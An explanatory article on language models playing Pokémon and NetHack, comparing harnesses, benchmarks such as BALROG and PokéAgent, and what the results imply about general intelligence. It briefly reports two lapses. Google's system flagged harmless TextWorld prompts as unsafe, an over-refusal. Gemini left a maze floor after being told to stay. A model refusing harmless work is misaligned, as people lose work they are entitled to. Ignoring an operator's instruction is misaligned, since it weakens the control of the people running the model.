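# Language models playing Pokémon and NetHack as evidence about intelligence

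## Why do language models play Pokémon and NetHack, and what is it supposed to show?

Claude Plays Pokémon is a livestream on the video platform Twitch in which Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, plays the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Red. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Recent ones also accept images and can operate other software. Anthropic started the stream in February 2025, and similar streams followed for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers have also scored language models on other games, including NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that is notoriously hard to win. People disagree about whether the results are signs of growing general intelligence or proof that the models have none.

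Anthropic made the experiment public when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that can reason at length in writing before it answers. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) compared it with earlier Sonnet models at playing Pokémon. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to beat three of the game's eight gym leaders, the bosses who award badges. Anthropic attributed the improvement to the model's trying several strategies and questioning its earlier assumptions, and expected the same abilities to be useful well beyond games.

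### How a model plays

Claude plays Pokémon in a loop. The software around it takes a screenshot of the game and passes it to Claude, together with some facts from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates. Claude then writes a paragraph of reasoning. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* quotes a typical one, in which Claude notes that a wild Zubat has interrupted the walk to square (24,24) and plans to flee such battles to save resources. Claude then asks for one or a few button presses. The software presses the buttons and takes a new screenshot, which starts the next round. Claude perceives nothing between screenshots, so it doesn't see the character walk or bump into a tree.

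A language model that runs in a loop like this is called an agent. The software that supplies its observations, tools, memory and prompts is called the harness, though some writers call it a scaffold. One cycle of observing, reasoning and acting is a step, and the 35,000 "actions" above are steps. A step may contain one button press or several, so step counts from different harnesses are not directly comparable.

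Harnesses also differ in the information they give the model. Some provide game-state data, which are facts such as coordinates and inventory that the harness reads from the game's memory and passes on as text. In a vision-only setup, the model gets only screenshots, without game-state data or a map. The 2025 stream used game-state data. David Hershey, the Anthropic engineer behind it, told Engadget that he had to let Claude read the game's memory because it so often misread the screen.

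Playing Pokémon also requires memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context window, and a playthrough produces far more than fits. The harness therefore removes older history as the game goes on, but keeps the notes the model has written for itself about where it has been and what it plans to do next. Good notes matter because Pokémon is a long-horizon task, meaning that it takes thousands of decisions that depend on one another, and an early error can spoil later ones.

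### What the two games demand

In Pokémon Red the player walks around a small cartoon country, catches creatures, trains them in turn-based battles and defeats eight gym leaders, then a final series of opponents. Some of the difficulty comes from the battles, where each type of creature is strong against some types and weak against others. Much of it comes from finding the way through caves and buildings and working out which person to talk to to advance the story. Every copy of the game has the same map, with the same trainers in the same places. The game is also forgiving, since a player whose whole team faints wakes up at a Pokémon Center, the game's hospital, and carries on.

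A person usually needs about 20 to 40 hours to finish the game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, put the figure at 26 hours and estimated that Claude's three-badge run took perhaps 140. Commenters doubted that 26 hours was typical of an average person rather than a practised gamer. One recalled being unable to leave the first room at the age of eight or nine, and Claude 3.0 Sonnet got stuck in the same room. To leave it, the player has to stand on a patch of carpet and press down.

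In NetHack, the player guides a hero down through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escapes with it through five still harder levels and offers it to a god, which players call ascending. Death is permanent, so after a hero dies the player must start a new game from the top. An algorithm creates new levels for each game (procedural generation), so no one can memorise a map.

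A good NetHack player knows how hundreds of things interact. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Medusa's Island, which lies across water. Water wipes the writing off scrolls, and a kraken may drown the hero. A can of grease helps with both, because a greased bag keeps scrolls dry and a kraken cannot grip greased armour. But if the can is cursed, the grease ends up on the hero's hands and the weapon slips out. Medusa's gaze kills at once, so the hero should arrive with a towel over the eyes or with a mirror. Even experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win.

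The same paper introduced the NetHack Learning Environment, the software that made NetHack a standard test in AI research. It leaves the game unchanged and adds an interface that gives a program the dungeon map, the hero's condition, the inventory and the game's messages, and lets it respond with one of 93 actions. Küttler and colleagues would count NetHack as solved once an agent wins ten times in a row, without retries, in dungeons it has not seen before and with randomly chosen heroes. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended comparing agents by in-game score in the meantime. The score is a rough guide, because it rises with depth, kills and gold, and some experts deliberately keep their scores low when they win.

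A 2021 NetHack competition showed that bots were still far from winning the game. Hand-written ("symbolic") bots, whose programmers spell out what to do in each situation, competed against neural networks, which mostly learned by trial and error from rewards. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that hand-written bots took the first three places. The best of them had a median score almost three times that of the best neural entry, which itself relied heavily on hand-written rules. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap between the two approaches at more than four to one.

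The winner's median score was 5,300 points, little better than a beginner's. Human games that end in ascension average nearly seven million. Some entries protected weak heroes by keeping them on the top levels, where the heroes tended to starve. This was a sensible way to raise the median score, but it didn't help win the game.

Much of the hand-written bots' lead came from their programmers' knowledge of the game. The programmers could code a plan such as "Find Minetown" directly, whereas a neural agent had to discover it by chance. Hambro and colleagues saw no clear way to give the agent the advice that human players look up in the NetHack Wiki. A language model, by contrast, has very probably been trained on the wiki. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models as agents, includes NetHack.

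### What Hershey and Togelius hoped to learn

Hershey began with Pokémon as a side project in June 2024. His job was to help Anthropic's customers build agents, and he told Engadget that he wanted a place to watch Claude "work over a very long period of time". His goal wasn't to beat the game, so he didn't program a route for Claude to follow. That would only have tested whether it follows instructions, which he already knew it did well. In the week of the launch he described the game to The Information as a "more visceral way of seeing general improvement on intelligence". His colleague Dianne Na Penn compared ordinary benchmarks to the SAT, the American college admission test, which doesn't measure how smart someone is. By January 2026 Hershey was also recommending the game as a way to evaluate models quantitatively, as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Why Your Childhood Pokémon Games Are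 the Newest Test for Advanced AI* (2026).

About a month into the stream, though, he said he did not know how useful Pokémon would be as a benchmark inside Anthropic. Claude might pick up a "tiny set of skills" and beat the game, after which researchers would learn little more from the benchmark. (Gemini finished the sister game Pokémon Blue that May, and later Claude models have finished Red.) The Information asked whether finishing the game would mean that artificial general intelligence (AI with something like the full range of human abilities) had arrived. Penn laughed and said "We'd be a lot closer", and Hershey said it would make him "question some things".

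Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, argued for using games to test intelligence long before language models could play them. He thinks intelligence involves continually deciding what to do next as well as recognising patterns, so a test of it needs a world to act in. Robots can act in the physical world, but they are slow and they break. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) pointed out that video games run cheaply and fast and draw on far more skills than chess does. Super Mario Bros. alone requires quick reactions, planning a path, predicting where enemies will be and weighing risk against reward.

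He also named the main weakness of his proposal, which is that getting better at one game need not make an AI more intelligent. In a car-racing competition he describes, the early winners trained neural networks to steer. Most of the best later entries steered with simple hand-written rules and used learning only for the shape of the track. They drove better because of clever engineering that "says very little about intelligence in general". To address this, he proposed testing programs on games that the programs' designers had never seen.

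That remedy explains why Togelius is enthusiastic about games as tests but sceptical about the models that play them. When the Pokémon streams appeared, he called games "incredibly interesting to test AI with" because they reflect so much of human thinking, according to NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*. But in a 2026 paper he and his colleagues wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen before. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, the test they would accept instead is whether a system can play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store after no more practice than a person would need.

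Much of the early press was blunter and focused on the failures. Claude spent nearly 80 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave near the beginning of the game. In *One of the World’s Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck*, an article on the news site Futurism, Landymore noted that children have been beating this game for generations. Landymore took Claude's struggles to show that the technology was far from acting on its own, let alone exceeding human abilities. The LessWrong post described Claude as worse than a six-year-old. Its author did not rule out general intelligence within two years, but thought it would require a new paradigm.

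### Two meanings of general intelligence

Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's summary of some 70 definitions, which describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet finds two ideas in this summary, competence across many tasks and efficiency at learning unfamiliar ones.

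In people, skill and intelligence go together. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who could learn chess could have learned many other things. A machine's designers can instead program the skill in or supply unlimited practice, and so "buy" as much performance as they like, as Chollet puts it. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence by itself, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its prior knowledge and experience. If two systems end up playing equally well, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice.

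What a finished game of Pokémon shows depends on which meaning of general intelligence a writer has in mind. If general intelligence is competence across many tasks, the game is one more item on a list that already includes translation and programming, and the whole list matters more than any one item. *AI GameStore* (2026) takes a similarly broad view. It argues that people invent games to prepare themselves for life, so a system that excelled at the whole range of human games would have shown human-like general intelligence. If general intelligence is efficiency at learning, the relevant facts are how much Claude knew about Pokémon beforehand and how quickly it improved. *Language and Thought* (2025) applies this standard, arguing that a system that could learn almost any video game to a human level, with a human amount of practice, would be a good candidate for general reasoning, and that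 no such system existed.

### The argument and its mirror image

To get from "this model plays well" to "this model is becoming generally intelligent" takes at least four premises.

1. The game needs general abilities. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, name perception, reasoning, memory and long-horizon planning. If a narrow trick is enough, as it was in the car races, a good result means little.
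2. The result is the model's own. A harness that draws the map or plans the route does some of the playing.
3. Success does not rest on recall. The danger is contamination, the presence of a test's content in the model's training data. Walkthroughs of Pokémon Red are all over the internet, and Claude knew the names of the gym leaders and their order before it pressed a button. Procedural generation protects NetHack against remembered maps, though not against remembered advice.
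4. Performance in the game predicts performance elsewhere. Anthropic relied on this premise when it expected the abilities Claude showed in Pokémon to help developers build agents for other work.

The argument from failure concludes that the model lacks general intelligence. Children finish Pokémon Red, so the game needs only ordinary abilities, yet the model fails at it or takes absurdly long. The argument assumes that the fault lies with the model's reasoning and not with a harness that shows it the game as a series of hard-to-read stills. It also assumes that failure at the game predicts failure at other long tasks. Here the model's recall of walkthroughs counts against it, because failing to find the way out of a cave looks worse for a player who has read every walkthrough than for one who has read none. Those who go on to conclude that general intelligence is a long way off must also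 assume that whatever the model lacks will be slow to arrive.

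## How much of a result belongs to the model and how much to the harness?

In April 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Claude at Pokémon, getting nearly twice as far in about 68,000 actions as Claude had in about 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, announced the result but added that the next best model was playing "with a different agent harness". *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a follow-up to the LessWrong post on Claude's progress, examined the difference in harnesses and concluded that nobody could tell which model was better.

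### The early Claude and Gemini harnesses

Claude's stream inspired Joel Zhang, an independent software engineer, to build his own harness for Pokémon Blue and run the Gemini stream with it. His harness and Claude's ran the same basic loop and gave the model written advice on how to play, but the details differed a good deal, as the table shows. The table draws on the follow-up post, Zhang's page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and a later comparison in *The PokeAgent Challenge* by Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026).

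| Part | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Overlaid with coordinates | Overlaid with a grid and more detailed labels |
| Game-state data | Location, walkable squares, condition of the team | Also the positions of objects and the type of each square |
| Map | No equivalent | A text map that filled in as Gemini explored |
| Pathfinding | A tool that walked to any valid square on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that planned routes through explored areas |
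| Other helper models | A critic | A critic and a specialist in boulder puzzles |
| Notes | Files that Claude wrote and reread | Summaries about every 100 actions; in June 2025 notes were still on Zhang's to-do list |
| Changes by the developer | Before the stream began | Throughout the first run |

The text map was a large advantage, because neither model could read the Game Boy screen well. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Zhang removed the images for one part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them. Gemini was in effect playing a text version of Pokémon, so its progress is little evidence that it could navigate from the images.

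People disagreed about whether Claude or Gemini had the better pathfinding tool. The follow-up post tentatively favored Claude's, which reliably walked to whatever square Claude picked. A commenter replied that Claude could only pick squares on the screen, so it still had to work out how to get around a long wall. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route to a square halfway across the map. This also helped Gemini keep track of what it was doing, since a model that spends a long time finding its way through a maze may forget its plan.

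The pathfinder was Gemini itself, prompted to work through a search algorithm in writing, rather than an ordinary route-planning program. It found routes of up to 50 actions, and once or twice it found routes as long as 150. The critic was also Gemini. Every 25 turns it reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next, drawing on what it remembered about Pokémon, which was often wrong. So some of the help in Gemini's harness was the model's own work, although Zhang was the one who saw that the model needed it.

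### Two Gemini runs

Gemini's first run began on March 28, 2025 and ended on May 2, when it became Pokémon champion after 813 hours. Zhang was developing the harness during the run. On April 14, for example, he added the pathfinder, and Gemini then solved a maze it had failed to solve before in the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base. He had told Gemini to stay on the floor with the maze, but it left anyway. Zhang says the only specific hint he gave was to talk to a certain gang member twice to get a key, because a bug in the game makes this necessary.

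The second run began on May 22 with a finished harness that Zhang left alone, and took 406.5 hours. It is much better evidence than the first run that Gemini could finish the game without anyone stepping in. But the harness may not be the only reason the time halved, since Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there was only one run of each kind. The second run also wasn't a fresh test of the whole system, because Zhang had spent the 813 hours of the first run finding out where Gemini got stuck in this game and had built helpers for those places.

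Neither run showed that Gemini was a better player than Claude. Testing that would have required swapping the models while leaving the harnesses unchanged. Zhang asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." Hershey had deliberately avoided building the strongest harness he could for Claude.

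A friend of the post's author tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the same simple harness. The models differed only slightly, and all of them struggled to get out of the first bedroom. Luck also matters in a game this long, so the author thought a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs. That might take a year, and by then there would be new models.

OpenAI's results are just as hard to compare. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 in 6,470 steps, while Claude took 35,000 to earn three badges, but step counts from different harnesses aren't equivalent. According to Karten and colleagues, GPT-5's harness also supplied its location and the colours of the squares around it, kept track of its goals and let it build its own map. By early 2026 GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had between them completed two later games, Crystal and Emerald, again in various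 harnesses.

### A race on equal terms

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition that Karten and colleagues ran from July to December 2025, was an attempt to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. One track was a speedrun, in which agents raced from the start of Pokémon Emerald to victory over the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. Every agent received the screen and a few facts about its team, such as health and levels. In the livestreams, the game paused while a model was thinking, but here it kept running, so slow reasoning added to an agent's time.

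The organisers describe a harness along five dimensions: what information about the game it gives the model, which tools it offers, how it stores memories, how the agent gets feedback on its decisions, and whether the model has had extra training for the task.

Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished the route.

| Player | Time (hours:minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | about 0:18:00 |
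| Winning entry, Heatz | 0:40:13 |
| Average human player | 1:22:05 |
| Best pure language-model entry | 1:29:17 |
| Organisers' harness with Gemini 3 Flash, average | about 2:24:00 |

Heatz used a language model only in preparation, to split the route into subgoals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by trial and error. The networks played faster than a language model can because they did not reason in words. The second-placed team used no language model.

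The organisers also ran five models in one harness of their own, a comparison the livestreams lacked. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Such a wide gap between the models must be partly due to the models themselves, though some of it may reflect how fast each one produces text. Claude's times also varied so much that a single playthrough is weak evidence.

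Changing the harness also made a big difference. When the organisers put the same kinds of models into Claude Code and similar harnesses, which companies had designed for programming, the agents lost track of where they were in the story. With a good harness, the team Deepest finished in 2:04:29 using Gemini 2.5 Flash, faster than the organisers did with Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and stronger model. Deepest's agent needed only 649 steps, the fewest of any team. Much of the planning was in a guidebook the team had given it, with advice for each milestone, including which starting Pokémon to choose against the first gym leader, and pictures of the buildings to look for.

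Karten and colleagues found that without a harness, the best models completed "effectively 0%" of the route. The models wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. The paper, published in March 2026, calls a harness a prerequisite for any progress. This seems right for the models of 2025, but it soon became outdated.

### Thinner harnesses

After Pokémon Blue, Zhang replaced the specialist helpers he had written for Gemini with general tools that let it run code, keep notes and create its own helpers. With these tools, Gemini finished Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, on hard mode in August 2025, and Pokémon Crystal in November. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because both models used the same harness, this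 comparison is clearer evidence of a better model than either of the Blue runs.

The same paper, published in May 2026, tested a minimal harness on Pokémon Emerald. The model got the screenshot, a text map of the squares in view, the buttons and a generic prompt. It had no stored memory, helpers or ready-made skills. The Pro model in the Gemini 3 series still reached 98% of the milestones up to the third gym. This doesn't directly contradict the finding from two months earlier, because the text map came from the game's memory, which spared the model much of the work of reading the screen, and the game waited while the model thought. But a strong model clearly no longer needed a hand-built pathfinder or guidebook to make progress.

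In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5, had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. Anthropic posted a time-lapse of the whole game and said that Fable 5 had used only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or game-state data. If a model can do that, it is interpreting the screen and finding routes itself rather than relying on a text map and a pathfinder.

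Anthropic's announcement left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the run, including the harness's code, the number of steps the game took, its cost and the number of earlier failed attempts. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze complained of most of these gaps before building a similar harness and getting Fable 5 to the first badge. The number of attempts is particularly important because one success in one attempt would suggest a far more reliable player than one success in twenty. Anthropic also did not describe the prompt or how Fable 5 kept its notes, so "vision-only" describes what the model saw but not what advice it had.

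*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, October 2026) offers a smaller but better documented comparison. Several models played Pokémon Blue from screenshots up to the first badge, all in the programming harness OpenCode. Three earned the badge, Claude Opus 5 in about 45 minutes of game time, GPT-5.6-sol in about 80 and Grok 4.6 in more than two hours. The human record is about 11 minutes. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, stalled near the start. Less than a year earlier, the PokéAgent organisers had included programming harnesses among their examples of what did not work. The games and routes differ, so this isn't an exact before-and-after test, but it fits the other evidence that the models themselves have improved.

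### When the model builds its own harness

In April 2025, a commenter on the follow-up post suggested it would be more interesting to let the model write its own harness. The author doubted that models could do this yet, because they didn't seem to understand their own flaws. Four months later, Gemini was doing some of it in Yellow Legacy, where it found a loophole that let it press a sequence of buttons at once and turned it into a reusable tool. In Crystal, it solved a switch puzzle by writing a table of which switch combinations opened which doors.

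Karten, Zhang and colleagues automated the process. In their system, also called Continual Harness, the model starts with the minimal harness and plays. Every so often the same model, in a second role called the Refiner, reads through the recent play and looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles or tools that fail. It then revises four things:

- the prompt with the player's instructions
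- the helper models
- the skills, some of which are small programs
- the stored memories.

The game continues from where it was. On Emerald, the Pro model now reached all the milestones, at a median cost of $130 instead of $215. The system also closed most of the gap in button presses between the minimal harness and one that experts had built by hand. Its navigation programs at first planned routes almost 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but soon planned routes less than 10% longer.

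Weaker models gained much less. Gemini Flash went from 77% of the milestones to 80% at best, at a higher cost. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, did worse with the self-built harness than with the minimal one, reaching at most 13% of the milestones instead of 20%.

The Flash-Lite result is a good reason to count tools that the model wrote as part of its own ability. If the system did the work regardless of the model, it should have helped Flash-Lite too. We also give people credit for the maps they draw and the checklists they write. Bad tools can then count against the model. To fly to the Power Plant in Yellow Legacy, Gemini deleted a menu tool and wrote a new one, with a note telling itself to trust the new tool's output. It then called the tool in the wrong format and was stuck for 1,003 turns.

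People designed the Refiner's routine, including when it should step in and what kinds of failure it should look for, so the model did not think of improving itself unprompted. More importantly, once Gemini has written a program that finds the shortest path, it no longer has to find its way through a cave by looking, and the result reflects its skill at programming. This is a real ability, and arguably a more useful one, but it isn't the one a child uses to get through the cave. Some runs also started with a harness saved from an earlier run. They were more efficient, but they had the benefit of practice, which matters to anyone who, like Chollet, defines intelligence by how little practice a system needs.

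### What counts as help?

The argument over the Pokémon streams was largely about Gemini's map. Zhang did not consider it cheating, because people build a map in their heads as they play and language models of the time could not. One could reply that building the map is part of what the game tests. The follow-up post argued more generally that with too much help "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". A commenter thought it was unreasonable to insist on a harness like Claude's, and impressive enough that a model could get so far with fairly light support.

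Two reports from autumn 2026 show how a result can depend on more than the model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a system that is not a language model and finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of choices. Claude Opus 5 helped it when it got stuck. Credit for the win belongs partly to Jev, partly to Claude and partly to whoever decided what went on the lists. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cleared a starting area in 40 minutes without dying, using the server's network traffic and database files instead of seeing the game. The run didn't test vision, but it may be a fair test of how a software agent would normally work, since such an agent would read data directly wherever it could.

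The best argument against insisting on a bare model is that people play games with maps, notes and walkthroughs, and companies don't deploy models without software around them. Even Fable 5 needed a program to take the screenshots and press the buttons. Results depend on harnesses outside games too. *Self-Harness* (2026) had agents revise their own harnesses for programming and other computer tasks, and their success rates rose by up to 132% in relative terms with the models unchanged. *Self-Harness* also argues that the best harness differs from model to model, so even a shared harness may favour one of the models being compared.

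So there is no single correct amount of help, and the right setup depends on what one wants to know:

| Setup | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Screenshots and buttons only | Can the model see, find its way and plan without aids? |
| Several models in one harness | Which model does best under these conditions? |
| One model in several harnesses | How much do the aids contribute? |
| The best harness that engineers can build | What can people achieve with this model today? |
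| A harness that the model builds itself | Can the model notice its weaknesses and work around them? |

The first setup is closest to what people imagine when they compare a model with a child playing Pokémon. The fourth is better evidence of what a company could automate. Gemini's 2025 win is an example of the fourth.

Although a model's success is less impressive when the harness provides aids, its failures are more informative. If a model still gets lost with a good map, poor vision is no longer a good explanation.

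## What do the long failures show?

Claude kept getting stuck in Pokémon Red for more than a year, in public and in a fairly simple harness. The four models that followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 reached the same obstacles faster but got no further in the story than it did. Claude Opus 4.5 got further late that year, Opus 4.6 took over in early 2026, and Opus 4.7 finished the game in May. Regular viewers described the stalls in enough detail that we can compare explanations for them.

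### From the gym to Victory Road

To reach the fourth gym, the player has to cut down a small tree. Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around the top of the building looking for a way in. It had linked the move Cut to getting in, and tried to cut through the roof. Eventually it gave up and played another part of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

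The next long stall was in Silph Co., a large office building where the player needs a key card lying on the floor in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps there, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. It had concluded that items on the ground were worthless. It rarely noticed the card, and when it did, it often mistook the card for an unimportant character. It eventually picked the card up for no apparent reason.

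In both places, what the model noticed seems to have depended on what it expected to find. Poor vision can't fully explain the failures, because the harness put a small text label on the card and the tree was much easier to find on the second visit. People can also miss someone in a gorilla suit while counting basketball passes, but they would rarely keep making such a mistake for weeks.

Opus 4.5 then needed another 112,000 steps to get through a mansion in which switches open and close barriers. At step 230,000 it was stuck in Victory Road, the cave before the final opponents. Opus 4.6 started a new game and reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, but then stayed there for months.

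### Could Claude see the switch?

In Victory Road, the player opens barriers by pushing boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles have more possible positions, so this method takes much longer, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

One viewer who had followed the stream closely thought Opus 4.5 and 4.6 failed because they could not see the switches. Another viewer disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that one tile looked different and sometimes wrote that it might be a switch, but more often took it for an item or a decoration and moved on.

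If the second viewer is right, several other weaknesses contributed:

- **Visual memory.** By this stage a child knows what an item looks like and can tell that the switch isn't one. Opus 4.6 didn't remember.
- **Search strategy.** The sensible plan is to look for the odd tile first and then push the boulder towards it. Opus 4.6 sometimes stated this plan, but then got distracted by a ladder or went back to bumping into walls in case there were invisible doors.
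- **Notes.** Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but it later deleted the note while tidying its files. False notes seem to have done more harm in the mansion, where Opus 4.5 kept recording its own mistakes as facts.

Opus 4.7 had better vision, saw the switches and got through. It could see them without the tool Hershey had given it for zooming in on the screen. This is good evidence that vision was a large part of the problem. But in one puzzle, Opus 4.7 had established from its notes and saved screenshots that the switch was to the left, and it still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

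Both viewers may be partly right, because Opus 4.6 was weak at both seeing and searching. A player with only one of these weaknesses can still find a switch, either by searching well or by recognising it easily.

The two models are hard to compare because there was only one full run of each and the harness changed in between. Besides the zoom tool, Opus 4.7 could save screenshots for later and press more buttons in one step. Nobody has published a run of Opus 4.6 in the newer harness. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away the item that teaches a Pokémon to dig. Earlier Claude models had used that move to escape from caves when they were stuck, and leaving a cave reset its puzzles.

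Opus 4.7's longer button sequences led one viewer to suspect that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Opus 4.7 clearly improved by finishing the game, but its lower step count may not be an improvement.

### Notes in place of memory

Playing does not change the model, so once something leaves the context window, the model keeps only its notes about it. One viewer compared Claude to a person with amnesia who cannot form new memories and writes everything down.

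This makes a false note very damaging. Suppose Claude misreads the screen and writes that a corridor is a dead end. Once the screenshot drops out of the context window, only the note is left. Claude then avoids the corridor and never sees anything that would correct the mistake. With Opus 4.5, a single wrong assumption in the notes could hold up the game for days.

Good notes helped models make progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but seldom read them, whereas Opus 4.5 could follow its own written directions back through places it had explored. Anthropic compared the notes of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4.6 after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had 31 files, which mostly recorded what characters had told it. Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into folders, including one with lessons from its own failures. Better notes were probably both a cause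 and a result of this progress, since a model that sees and reasons better also writes more useful notes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar trouble with false information. In Pokémon Blue, a guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. According to Google's report on Gemini 2.5, the model confused the versions and spent many hours looking for the tea. The report calls this kind of problem context poisoning, in which a false goal gets into a model's summaries and can take a very long time to remove.

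The same report describes Gemini's "panic" when its team was low on health. The model's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and it sometimes stopped using its pathfinder. The word "panic" describes this behaviour and doesn't imply that the model felt anything. A model that stops using a tool under these conditions may use it well an hour later, so a bad stretch of play is weak evidence of what the model can't do.

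Two comparisons suggest how much models lose by relying on notes. Both use ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a complete log of everything it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the agent scored 41% with the log and 24% when it had to rely on whatever it chose to save. If the agent had the log, deleting its own files after every turn made almost no difference. An agent that writes notes has to guess what will matter later, and Opus 4.6 guessed wrong when it deleted its description of the switch. An agent with a log can search for a detail once it knows it needs it.

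ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning. Some of what looks like poor reasoning on long tasks must therefore result from lost information.

Keeping notes doesn't guarantee learning either. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers 30 times, giving them the rulebook and encouraging them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert human's.

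### What BALROG found in 2024

*BALROG* allows more systematic comparisons than the Pokémon streams, because it tests each model several times on six kinds of games, most of them much shorter:

| Game | What the agent does | Time a person needs to master it |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions such as "pick up the grey key" | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores and cooks in a world made only of text | Minutes |
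| Crafter | Gathers resources, makes tools and survives | Hours |
| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by pushing words around to change the rules | Hours |
| MiniHack | Completes short tasks built from parts of NetHack | Hours |
| NetHack | Plays the full game | Years |

For NetHack, the benchmark measures progression using a large collection of human games instead of the in-game score. It calculates how often players who had reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win, and gives the agent the higher of the two resulting percentages. A progression of 20% means that the agent reached a point from which about one human game in five ended in victory. The agent's own chance of winning may be lower, because people who get that deep have usually collected good equipment on the way, while an agent may have just run down the stairs.

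In 2024 the best models averaged about a third of the available points across the six games when they played from text. Adding images lowered GPT-4o's average from 32% to 23%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with them. OpenAI's o1-preview did best in NetHack, with an average of 1.57%. The Gemini models' score of zero in TextWorld doesn't measure their ability, because Google's own system flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe.

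The models often failed to act on what they knew. GPT-4o correctly answered five questions about NetHack, including whether it is dangerous to eat rotten food and what happens if the hero takes the stairs up from the first level (the game ends). When it played, it still ate rotten food and took those stairs. *BALROG* calls this a knowing-doing gap.

One explanation is that a model has to notice the danger itself while playing, whereas a question points it out. This can't fully explain the gap, because models also died from overeating when their instructions warned them against it. The gap makes a model's answers to questions about a game a poor guide to how it will play.

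### NetHack in 2026

Scores stayed low for a long time with the benchmark's standard agent, which shows the model only the last 16 observations and gives it no tools. The table combines leaderboard averages from *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) with the best individual games that Fox and colleagues list. The averages are not comparable with the best games.

| Model | Setup | Progression in NetHack |
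|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard agent | 2.0% on average |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard agent | 2.6% on average |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Standard agent | 6.8% on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard agent | 20.6% in the best of five games |
| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox, a harness for NetHack | 12.6% in the best of 37 games |
| GPT-5.6 | Programming harness with a full log | 25.7% in the best of ten first games |

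The averages are uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's average has a standard error of 3.2 points, and one or two good games probably raised it a lot, which would explain why the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower.

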